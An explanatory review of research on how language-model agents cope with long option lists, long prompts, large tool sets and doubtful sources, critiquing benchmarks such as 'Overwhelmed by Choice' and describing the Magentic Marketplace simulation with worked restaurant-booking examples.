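# How language-model agents handle too many options, doubtful sources and pressure to act

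## What it means for an agent to be overloaded

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task in steps. The model receives a goal and a set of actions it may take, such as searching a website, sending a message or making a payment. It picks an action, ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the result as text before picking the next action. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model takes a final action or signals that it has finished.

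Language-model agents can shop, book and pay on a user's behalf, often choosing from longer lists than a person would read. A common worry is that they choose badly when they have too many options or too much material. Calling this overload requires evidence that the length of the list caused the bad choice and that the models of 2026 still fail in this way.

### One agent, 100 restaurants

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday, near the office, for under $40 a person, with a gluten-free option for one guest. The agent searches a booking site and gets 100 listings in pages of 20. It can ask for the next page, open a listing, look for reviews elsewhere, message a restaurant or book a table. The text it reads accumulates in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, until the window fills or the software trims it.

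This can go wrong at several points. The best restaurant may be on page five of the results, which the agent never requests. The agent may open the right listing but miss the line about gluten in thousands of words of text. It may book the first place that fits the budget without checking that the kitchen opens on Fridays, or it may rely on a false listing. All of these failures lead to a bad booking, but they need different remedies. Shortening the list, for example, doesn't help an agent that accepts false listings.

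The number of options an agent faces can also be hard to determine. For example, a site may list 100 restaurants when the agent has seen only 20 and opened four. Researchers call the options put before a chooser the consideration set. This set is known when an experimenter lists the options in the prompt, but an agent working in a loop determines it through its own searches.

### More text, more options, more disagreement

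A hundred listings usually contain more text than ten, more candidates, and more chances for sources to contradict each other. An experimenter can vary each of these separately. Expanding ten restaurant entries from a line to a page each adds only text. Cutting 100 entries to a few words each increases the number of options while keeping the total length about the same. Two short sentences are enough to create a conflict, if a listing describes a restaurant's kitchen as gluten-free and a reviewer reports falling ill there. A larger context window lets the agent read both sentences, but the agent still has to decide which one to act on.

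Studies can easily confuse one kind of load with another. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested several models on the same 600 short user requests while raising the number of possible answers from 5 to 150. One small model, Laya, can take in only 512 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). At 150 options, 24 of the options did not fit within that limit, and the system rejected the question. The length of the text caused this failure, though on a chart it looks like the effect of too many options. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 0.995 accuracy to 0.942 on the same requests.

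The amount of detail about each option is a separate factor. Consumer researchers have long argued for separating the number of products from the number of attributes described for each, because extra attributes can make products easier to tell apart, while extra products can force harder trade-offs.

### Human research on choice overload

The claim that too many options do harm comes from consumer psychology. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six exotic jams or 24. More shoppers approached the larger display, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In a companion study with chocolates, people who chose from 30 rated their choice 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while those who chose from six rated theirs 6.3. The jam result is still popular.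 An Associated Press article carried by WTOP in 2026 repeated it and quoted the psychologist Barry Schwartz as saying that "hundreds of studies" show the same pattern.

The pooled evidence is much weaker than that. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. It measured overload with Cohen's d, the difference between the small-list and large-list groups divided by the spread within them, with positive values meaning overload. The average was 0.02, with a 95% interval from -0.09 to 0.12. One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 participants at a German supermarket and found no harm. Published papers reported overload somewhat more often than unpublished ones. The results varied more than sampling error would readily explain, so the near-zero average could hide harm in some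 settings and benefit in others. For instance, people with expertise or firm preferences did better with more options.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined that variation using 99 observations covering 7,202 people. It identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a difficult task, a complex set of options, uncertain preferences, and a wish to minimise effort. The overall effect became statistically significant once the analysis accounted for these conditions. The two teams had already argued in print over the 2010 result, which the original team defended in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*.

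Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain how both results could be true. Satisfaction may rise with the number of options, peak and then fall. Nearly all the experiments compared only two list sizes. If the peak lies at 12, comparing 6 options with 12 shows a benefit, comparing 12 with 24 shows harm, and comparing 6 with 24 may show no difference. For people familiar with the products, the peak probably comes at a larger number of options, which would make the results vary further. Zhang and Xu argue that only a curve of this shape could have produced the pattern of conflicting results in the literature, so overload does exist. Their argument doesn't establish how large the effect is in any given shop, and nobody can tell where the peak lies from the length of the list alone. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*,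 a field study of a food delivery platform, found that a growing selection attracted new customers but made purchases less frequent.

These findings can't be assumed to hold for a model without new evidence. The human experiments mostly measured satisfaction, regret, or whether people bought anything at all, and they seldom had an objective standard for a good choice. With an agent, the quality of the choice matters more than whether it makes one, because its user cares whether the restaurant meets the request, and an agent told to book will usually book something. The proposed human mechanisms don't apply either. They involve tiredness, anticipated regret and a small working memory, whereas a model is limited by its context window and by how reliably it picks out the relevant line. Extra options could affect agents more or less than they affect people, so the near-zero average effect in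 people doesn't show that agents are unaffected.

### Models that play overloaded people

Some papers appear to bridge the gap by having language models act as human choosers. In *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted simulated shoppers for testing automated sales assistants, but existing ones didn't hesitate enough. When the researchers raised the overload from low to severe, PersonaLens, an existing simulated shopper, went from buying in 60% of electronics sessions to 70%. With 40 sessions per condition, that is a difference of four purchases, so the rise means little, but there was no sign of the decline the researchers wanted.

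They got the decline by adding it. A language model rates the situation on several overload factors, and a formula with coefficients from the 2015 human meta-analysis converts the ratings into a total effect *d*. The probability of accepting a suitable product is then

$$P = \sin^2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{0.5} - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

The shopper accepts half the time when *d* is zero and about 26% of the time when *d* is 0.5, with a random draw deciding each case. With this module attached, PersonaLens fell from 90% to 35%. The module is a reasonable way to build a more lifelike test customer, but using the drop as evidence about overload in models is circular, because the drop comes from an equation based on human data. The unmodified shoppers' steady rate of buying doesn't prove immunity either, because it doesn't measure whether they bought the right thing.

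The simulation in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (Dai and Liu, 2026) is more informative because it measures quality objectively. Dai and Liu had a DeepSeek model play 90 Chinese college applicants, each ranking eight programmes from a card of 414, and scored the lists against real admission cutoffs. After the simulated applicants read a feed of twenty online items, list quality changed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated anxiety rose from 4.64 to 4.96 out of 7.

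The anxiety figure probably shows the model giving a plausible answer about how an applicant feels after a worrying feed, not the model under strain. The feed averaged 1,554 characters, a trivial addition of about 5% to the roughly 33,000 characters in the card of programmes that the model already had. Dai and Liu describe the agents as simulations and treat the results as mechanisms to test on real people. For the study of agents, their most useful number may come from a robustness check. When the model wrote its initial list a second time with no new information, 52% of the programmes on it changed, though the quality stayed the same. A researcher who adds 90 restaurants and sees a different booking therefore can't tell whether the added options caused the change until they have also repeated the original request.

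### Why extra options should not hurt

Economists have a simple reason to expect no harm from a longer list. If an agent would have booked the best of ten restaurants, it can still book that one after 90 more appear, and it can do better if a newcomer is better. Where *A* is the short list, *B* a longer list that contains it, and *v(x)* the value of restaurant *x* to the user,

$$\max_{x \in B} v(x) \ge \max_{x \in A} v(x)$$

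Applying this inequality to actual behaviour requires assuming free disposal, which means that a chooser can discard unwanted options at no cost. Human choice overload was surprising because it contradicts this assumption. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that it also violates regularity, the standard axiom that adding options never raises the probability of choosing one that was already available. Shoppers could leave without jam at both tables, but the share who did rose from 70% at the table with fewer jams to 97% at the table with more.

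For people, the usual reply is that ignoring options takes effort. *Set Size and Donation Behavior*, a study of charitable giving, argues that more options should help anyone able to weigh all the relevant information, but that people have limited cognitive resources. Ignoring options may take a model some work too, because it has to process a listing before it can dismiss it. Being able to ignore extra options therefore doesn't rule out overload. But anyone who reports a loss still has to explain what caused it, and several possible causes have little to do with overload.

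Noise is the most ordinary of them. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, fits the accuracy of four models with a formula that assumes a model always gets a fraction *a* of the questions right and guesses at random on the rest. With *k* choices,

$$\text{accuracy}(k) \approx a + \frac{1-a}{k}$$

If a model can answer 60% of questions (*a* = 0.6) and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 80% with two choices and 64% with ten. The 16-point drop comes entirely from random guesses being right less often. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that accuracy declines across tasks and model families as lists grow. Such results need to be compared with a baseline like this one before anyone calls them a breakdown.

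Adding options can also make an agent less likely to pick the best one while leaving the user better off. Suppose restaurant quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the agent's estimate of each restaurant has an independent error with the same standard deviation. If the agent books the restaurant with the highest estimate, it gets one about 1.1 points above average when choosing among ten and about 1.8 points above average when choosing among 100, even though it is less likely to find the single best among 100. This can happen without the estimates becoming any noisier, provided the added restaurants are as good as the original ten.

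Added options are often worse than the first ones. Search engines tend to put the most relevant results first, so a longer list can lower the average quality. If ten restaurants average 4.5 stars and the next 90 average 3.5, the overall average drops to 3.6, and an agent that picks at random 40% of the time loses about a third of a star on average. An agent that stops after reading ten listings does equally well on average with ten or 100 in random order, unless the additions push better restaurants out of the part it reads.

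The remaining explanation is interference, where the mere presence of other options changes how the model judges two that were already there. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a small model built for picking from lists, tested for interference directly and found it in both models examined. Unexpectedly, the added options helped the correct answer against the rival it was compared with. Interference is the closest thing to overload in the strict sense, but it does not necessarily make the choice worse.

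### Credibility, vigilance and haste as measurements

Besides handling long lists, an agent has to judge what it reads and decide when it has read enough. Everyday words for how it does this, such as "gullible", "careful" and "impulsive", suggest a temperament, but researchers need quantities they can count.

Source credibility is how much reason a claim's origin, rather than its content, gives to believe it. To measure how much it affects an agent, an experimenter changes the attribution of a claim but keeps the wording the same, since different wording could also change the result. For example, "This kitchen failed its hygiene inspection in June" might come from the city's register in one run and from an anonymous reviewer in another. The effect of the source is the difference in how often the agent avoids the restaurant.

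Vigilance is the ability to use helpful advice and reject harmful advice. Measuring it requires comparing an agent's baseline performance, the share of tasks it solves without advice, with its performance when given good advice and when given bad advice. For example, suppose an agent picks a suitable restaurant 60% of the time without advice. If good advice raises that to 90% and bad advice lowers it to 20%, the agent follows whatever it is told. If the figures are 61% and 59%, it ignores advice, so bad advice does little harm but good advice is wasted. Figures of roughly 85% and 57% would count as vigilance. A test that includes only bad advice can't distinguish a vigilant agent from one that ignores all advice.

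Hasty action means committing to a choice before making comparisons or checks that were available. The term describes what an agent does and doesn't imply impatience. The record of an agent's actions shows how many listings it opened before booking and whether it looked up Friday's hours first. Research on people uses similar counts. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, had participants reveal facts about two options one click at a time and decide when to stop. Their design shows why a low count alone is weak evidence of haste. When each new fact adds less than the last, stopping early is sensible, but when the value of new facts dips and then climbs, someone who stops early misses the most useful ones.

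So researchers who count skipped checks should also make the agent perform them and see whether its choice changes. The same logic applies to first-proposal bias, the tendency to accept the first offer received whatever its quality. Researchers reported this bias in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market of buying and selling agents. Presenting the same offers in a different order shows how much of an offer's success comes from arriving first.

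## Laboratory tests with longer lists and longer texts

A multiple-choice test is the simplest way to find out whether extra options make a model choose worse. The experimenter knows the right answer, puts every option in the prompt and can add wrong ones without changing the question. The model doesn't search, open pages or pay for anything, so the result applies only to the step where an agent already has all the listings and must pick one.

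### From 5 options to 640

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Cincinnati gave models questions with 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. Exactly one option was right, and the wrong ones are called distractors. The team used open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families and drew 200 questions from each dataset. The tasks ranged from sorting products into categories to answering exam questions, but most of the analysis concerns two of them. In HotpotQA the model picks the passage relevant to a question, and in MIMIC it picks a diagnosis for a hospital patient.

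Accuracy fell on every dataset as the lists grew longer. In a repeat of the HotpotQA test with 1,000 questions, Qwen3-30B fell from 99.3% with five options to 91.2% with 160. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, fell from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Phi-4-mini from 88.0% to 28.7%. The margin of error for these figures is at most about three percentage points. The MIMIC test also included longer lists and a commercial model, GPT-5.4, which got 98.5% right with five options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. None of the three open models in that test got more than about 9% right with 640.

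### How far accuracy falls without overload

These drops look dramatic, but a model that never gets overloaded could show them too. Suppose each distractor has a fixed chance *p* of beating the right answer, whatever else is on the list, and that these mistakes are independent of one another. With *N* options,

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = (1-p)^{N-1}$$

If *p* is 0.5%, accuracy is 98% with five options, 91% with 20, 67% with 80 and 45% with 160. Accuracy falls even though the model judges each distractor equally well on every list, because it has 159 chances to go wrong on the longest list and four on the shortest.

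The five-option results give a value of *p* for each model, and the formula then predicts its accuracy with 160 options.

| Model and dataset | 5 options, observed | 160 options, predicted | 160 options, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, HotpotQA | 99.3% | 76% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 95.3% | 15% | 62.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4, MIMIC | 98.5% | 55% | 77.5% |
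| Phi-4-mini, MIMIC | 85.0% | under 1% | 9.0% |

All the models did better than the formula predicts, so the drop in accuracy is not by itself evidence of overload. Overload is still possible, though, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard. In practice, some have several distractors close to the right answer and others have none. As the list grows, a model starts getting the hard questions wrong early but continues to answer the easy ones correctly however long the list gets. Accuracy therefore falls more slowly, which could hide some real deterioration.

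The predictions also depend on very few answers. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with five options, which means it made three mistakes in 200 questions. If it had made only one, the formula would have predicted 82% with 160 options and 45% with 640, fairly close to its actual scores.

The team also had models compare the options two at a time and then combined the results. Accuracy still fell as the number of options grew. A model that sees only two options at once can hardly be overloaded by a long list, so accumulated mistakes are a better explanation. Asking the models to reason step by step, criticise their first choice or study worked examples didn't stop the decline either.

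### The shrinking gold margin

To find the cause, the team examined the models' scores. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, and an option's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes that option's number. The gold margin is the right answer's score minus that of the strongest distractor:

$$\text{gold margin} = s_{\text{right}} - \max_{j \,\in\, \text{distractors}} s_j$$

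A positive margin means the model prefers the right answer. As the number of options on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the average margin, adjusted for answer length, fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to -0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to -0.45 for Phi-4-mini. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distractors' scores held fairly steady while the right answer's score dropped sharply. The team calls the falling margin "gold-margin collapse" and attributes it mainly to weakening confidence in the right answer rather than stronger competition from the distractors.

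That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so each added option lowers the probability of the rest. A model might, for example, give every option a fixed weight and divide it by the total to get a probability. With five options, the right answer might weigh 20, the strongest distractor 2 and the other three 1 between them. The right answer then has a probability of 87% and the strongest distractor 9%. With 160 options, the strongest distractor might weigh 8 and the other 158 weigh 72 between them. The right answer still weighs 20, but its probability drops to 20%, while the strongest distractor is at 8%. This is the pattern the team observed.

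The margin shrinks in this imaginary model too, because the strongest of 159 distractors is usually stronger than the strongest of four. Gold-margin collapse on its own therefore adds little to what the fall in accuracy already shows. To show that a longer list distorts a model's judgement, researchers need a direct test for interference, like the one in *Rigel-Ladon*.

### Why early options win

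The order of the options also matters, which the fixed-error baseline can't explain because order plays no part in it. The right answers were spread evenly over the list, so an unbiased model would make about 20% of its choices from each fifth. On MIMIC with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. Since only a fifth of the right answers were in the first fifth, Llama-3.1-8B couldn't have scored above 39% even if every choice it made from the rest of the list had been correct.

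The team calls this early-option dominance. They numbered the list backwards to check whether the models were just picking small numbers, and the models still favoured the options that came first. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of the text when it produces an answer. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options but still tended to choose early ones, so uneven attention doesn't readily explain the bias.

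A further test varied the position of the right answer. The team took a question with 80 options, left out the right answer and noted which distractor the model preferred. They then put the right answer back at different points in the list. The later it came, the more often Llama-3.1-8B stayed with the distractor, although some stronger models recovered slightly when the right answer was near the end.

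The team describes this as an earlier preference becoming hard to overturn. But the model reads the whole list before it answers, so it may never have formed an earlier preference and may just give late options less weight. In this respect the test is closer to the position effects on shopping pages than to first-proposal bias, where offers can arrive one after another.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, found little sign of this bias in a stronger model. They asked five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 4 to 100 Korean sentences. For each of 30 faulty sentences and each list size, they drew new distractors and a new order 1,000 times. On the harder version of the task, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with 100, but its choices stayed spread over the list,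 with 14% in the first 20 places and 16% in the last 20. HyperCLOVAX-Think, a weaker model, made 71% of its choices in the first 20 places and got 21% right. The bias may therefore come partly from difficulty, with some models choosing from near the top of the list when they can't tell the options apart, although A.X-4.0 favoured options near the end.

The fixed-error baseline can't explain one of Lee and Son's results. On the easier version, EXAONE-4.0 got 99.8% right with four options. From that, the formula predicts about 95% with 100 options, but the model got 71.4%. Uneven difficulty between questions would only have made the fall smaller, so the long prompt did make this model worse. The extra text may be part of the reason. When Lee and Son added irrelevant text to the 100-option prompts, EXAONE-4.0's accuracy varied by 19 points depending on what they added and where. Gemini 3 Pro's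 accuracy on the easier version didn't change. On the harder version, it got 85.7%, well above the 67% that the formula predicts, so a fixed error rate is enough to explain its decline.

### Splitting and shuffling the list

*Overwhelmed by Choice* tested whether shorter lists help by splitting the options into small groups. The model picks a winner from each group, then chooses among the winners in the same way until one is left. The paper also tested shuffling, in which the model goes through the full list several times in different orders and then chooses among the options it picked.

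Both methods reportedly gain roughly 20 points with 160 options on HotpotQA and MIMIC. A more detailed comparison on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B also gives the costs.

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Splitting | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |

Splitting gained 13.5 points here, somewhat less than the summary suggests. It needed many more calls than shuffling but took less time, because the software can process the groups in parallel. The shuffling result is harder to trust, because shuffling averaged only 54.4%, below the single pass, when the team repeated the test with five different sets of random orders on the same model, dataset and list length.

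The gain from splitting is informative because a consistent chooser would get nothing from it. If the model gave each option a fixed score, the best option would win its own group and every later round. For groups *G*₁ to *G*ₘ,

$$\max_{x} s(x) = \max\left(\max_{x \in G_1} s(x), \ldots, \max_{x \in G_m} s(x)\right)$$

Shuffling wouldn't change the winner either. The gain therefore shows that the model's judgement of an option varies with the other options in the prompt, their order, or chance differences between calls.

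Splitting the options into small groups could raise accuracy considerably just by reducing the opportunities for random error. The 42 calls are consistent with groups of five, which reduce 160 options to one in four rounds. The right answer is then compared with at most 13 distractors instead of 159. If each comparison carried an independent risk of error, at the rate that gives 57.5% accuracy in a single pass, splitting would raise accuracy to about 96%. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 71%, so most of its mistakes probably come from distractors that also beat the right answer in small groups.

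Part of the gain may also come from position. No option in a group of five is lower than fifth, so splitting the list both shortens it and removes most of the bias toward early options. The comparison can't show which of these helped. Running the full list several times in the same order, and several times in different orders, would at least separate the effect of position from chance.

The drawback of splitting is that a right answer that loses in its first group is eliminated. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones. An agent choosing among 100 restaurants could compare ten groups of ten and then the ten winners, which takes 11 calls.

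### Longer texts

A list of 160 options is about 14,000 tokens long on HotpotQA and about 19,000 on MIMIC, so some of the decline could come from length. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that longer inputs can hurt performance even when the task stays the same.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered. The models did worse as the text grew, especially when the question and the sentence had little wording or meaning in common. The sentence's position in the text made no notable difference.

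Chroma also distinguished irrelevant text from distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. When unsure, the Claude models often declined to answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. An agent that answers confidently may go on to act on its mistake, for example by booking the wrong restaurant, whereas one that declines can search again.

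In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Models did much better with a 300-token extract than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both. But models given the extract didn't have to find the relevant passages, so the comparison measures the difficulty of searching as well as the effect of length.

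In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of prompt length from the difficulty of finding information in the prompt. They put filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them, and checked separately whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

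Du and colleagues then replaced the filler with blank space, and finally blocked the model from attending to the filler. Even then, 30,000 blocked tokens cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding three numbers from 97% to 47%, although only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. They relate this drop to a bias that models acquire in training, which makes them handle some positions in a text less well than others.

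The commercial models in the study mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and one on exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on mathematics. Claude's reported loss of 67.6 points on exam questions would leave it at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in how Claude answered, or in how the researchers scored it, seems more likely than a loss of reasoning ability. The paper also lists identical Claude scores for two unrelated tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about its Claude results.

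*Overwhelmed by Choice* found much smaller effects in its control experiment, which kept the choice the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, none of the three models lost more than half a point, and Phi-4-mini improved by up to seven points. On MIMIC, all three got worse. Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 8.5 points from a base of 56%, Phi-4-mini up to 5.5 and Qwen3-30B up to 4.5.

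This was an easy test of length. The filler was one short passage repeated up to 160 times, and it stated that it had nothing to do with the question. At its longest, it was only about half the length of a prompt with 160 options. Even so, the results suggest that length matters less than the number of options. The arXiv dataset, where the model assigns a scientific paper to a category, also supports this, because accuracy fell as the list grew even though 160 options take up only about 1,400 tokens.

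Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the difference between their results easier to interpret. In the study by Du and colleagues, its score on exam questions fell by about 16 points with 7,500 blocked tokens. In the control, its score rose slightly on HotpotQA and fell by several points on MIMIC. Extra text may interfere less with picking out a relevant passage than with working out a diagnosis or solving a problem, though the studies also used different filler and put it in different places. Du and colleagues found a simple remedy for cases where the model can find the facts. The model first copies them out, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%.

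### Number of items against length in newer models

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested the effects of item count and text length separately in more recent models. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 2 and 2,000 short items and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time. The task is similar to an agent reading 100 restaurant listings at once and counting the ones with gluten-free food.

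Accuracy fell gradually at first. All the models were noticeably worse above 200 items, and at 2,000 none got more than 20% of the totals right. Averaged over all list sizes, GPT-5 got 81.8% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.3%.

Success correlated more strongly with the number of items (-0.61) than with the length of the text (-0.37). Among prompts with the same number of items, length had no significant link to success. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant text that lengthened the average item from 136 to 326 tokens, success rates stayed about the same. Changing the order of the items also made little difference. They left the most expensive models out of these follow-up tests to save money, so the finding about length is less certain for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

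The fixed-error baseline applies here too, because an exact total usually requires every item to be right. A model with a 0.5% risk of error on each item would judge all of them correctly in only 37% of lists with 200 items and in fewer than 1% of lists with 1,000. A risk that small could easily go unnoticed when the model judges each item once on its own. The collapse at large numbers therefore doesn't show that the models judge individual items less accurately when there are many of them.

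Some failures did come from handling many items together. Models sometimes judged every item correctly but still gave the wrong total. They left out part of the list in 171 of 4,620 runs, and suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those. GPT-5 Nano accounted for 19 of the 27. A user whose agent skipped some listings would usually get no warning.

### Agents with too many tools

Agents also choose among tools, which are the actions they can take. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to describe what they offer to a model. If an agent loads every description into its prompt, the list can become very long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens.

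If an agent has too many tools, their descriptions no longer fit in its context window. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent built on a Qwen model completed nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and again with 200. With 2,000, the descriptions overflowed the window and it completed none. A version that wrote code to call the tools, without loading every description each time, still completed nine of ten with 2,000. The first agent clearly failed at 2,000 because the descriptions were too long, not because it had trouble choosing a tool. Ten tasks are too few to reveal a modest decline between 42 and 200 tools.

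Some of the benefit or harm from switching to code may be unrelated to the number of tools. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), the switch raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 10.6 points on a set of 309 tasks and left Claude Opus 4.8's unchanged at 84.8%. On tasks that needed several calls in parallel, it lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on average.

The evidence for a decline before the point of overflow is modest. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) added between two and ten unnecessary tools to planning tasks. Gemini 3 Pro planned correctly on 74.5% of tasks with two extra tools and 67.1% with ten. Judging from the percentages, each setting had about 150 tasks, so the difference is 11 tasks and could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no steady decline, scoring 70.5% with two extra tools, 58.0% with four, 74.5% with six and 70.5% with ten. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found a slight downward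 trend in the performance of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B as the number of available tools grew.

A shorter list can help if it still contains the right tool. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. A search system ranks all the tools by relevance, and the program goes down the ranking until it decides to stop. Its reward for including the right tool depends on how unlikely that would have been by chance. With one right tool among *N*, a random list of *K* tools includes it with probability *K/N*, so the reward is

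$$\log_2\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Doubling the length of the list therefore lowers the reward by one unit. From a set of 370 tools, the program showed about seven on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time, almost as often as a fixed list of 50 did.

The shorter lists also seemed to help the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with lists of varying length and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. When the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. Five tools are far too few to strain a 2026 model's context window, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Each plausible alternative gives the model another chance to choose wrongly, as in the fixed-error baseline.

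When a search system shortens the list of tools, it can leave out ones the agent needs. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a search step found only 65% of the needed tools when there were 200 to search and 44% when there were 2,000. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), where the agent did its own searching, an agent running on GPT-5.5 found 90% of the relevant tools, but only about a fifth of the tools it selected were relevant.

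Choosing a tool is only one step in a task, and most failures in practice may occur elsewhere. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 models on real MCP servers with irrelevant tools mixed in. Of roughly 6,900 failures, 36.7% involved tool use. The rest came from misunderstanding the task, stopping before there was enough evidence, or drawing the wrong answer from what the tools returned. Some weaker agents often failed without using any tool, as o3 Pro did in 40.1% of its failed runs, although the tasks required outside information. The newest models more often finished the task but misread or wrongly combined the evidence they had collected.

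## Simulated markets and shops

In a simulated market, unlike a multiple-choice test, an agent has to search for its options, ask questions, wait for replies and pay. The experimenters invent the customers and the shops, so they still know which purchase was best. But an error at any of these steps can lead to a bad purchase, which makes it harder to tell whether a long list of search results caused it.

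### How Magentic Marketplace works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market in which every customer and every business had its own language-model agent to buy or sell for it. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

One customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent has this request and the average price of the dish, but no list of the restaurants that serve it. Each restaurant's agent has that restaurant's menu, prices and amenities, but no information about what Alice wants or would pay.

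The agents can do five things: search, send a text message, propose an order, pay and fetch new messages. Only a customer's agent can search or pay, and only a business's agent can propose an order, which lists items, quantities and prices. A search returns names and short descriptions. One restaurant's description mentions "creative cocktails" and "fresh salsas" but not its live music, so an agent whose customer needs live music has to ask.

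To create the businesses, the team wrote several menus for each customer, combining the items that customer wanted with other dishes. They set the prices at random and gave only some of the businesses the amenities the customer wanted. With 300 businesses for 100 customers, there are three per customer, and most of the other 297 are probably useless to Alice.

### What a purchase is worth

The team scored each purchase in dollars. For customer *i* and purchase *j*,

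$$U_{ij} = V_i \times F_{ij} - P_j$$

*U* is the customer's utility, and *P* is the price paid. The fit *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a full match is worth to the customer, which the team set at twice the average price of the wanted items. Consumer welfare is the sum of *U* over all purchases.

Suppose the flautas plate costs $10.99 on average, so that a full match is worth $21.98 to Alice. If her agent buys it for $9.50 from a restaurant with both amenities, she gains $12.48. If the restaurant has no live music, the purchase is worth nothing to her and she loses $9.50. If the agent buys nothing, she neither gains nor loses.

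A missing amenity therefore counts for far more in the formula than a high price. Alice loses $2.50 if she pays $12 instead of $9.50 at a suitable restaurant, but $21.98 if she chooses one without live music.

It also makes a modest rise in mistakes look dramatic. If every agent buys once at the average price, a suitable purchase gains as much as an unsuitable one loses. When a share *q* of purchases is suitable,

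$$\frac{\text{welfare}}{\text{welfare if every purchase were suitable}} = 2q - 1$$

If the share of suitable purchases falls from 100% to 67% because agents buy the wrong thing, welfare falls by about two thirds. If the agents bought nothing instead, welfare would fall that far only if two thirds of customers went without.

### Good and poor search results

The team compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing among the businesses that serve the wanted items: pick one at random, pick the cheapest, pick at random among those with the right amenities, or pick the cheapest of those with the right amenities. The last rule gives the highest possible welfare.

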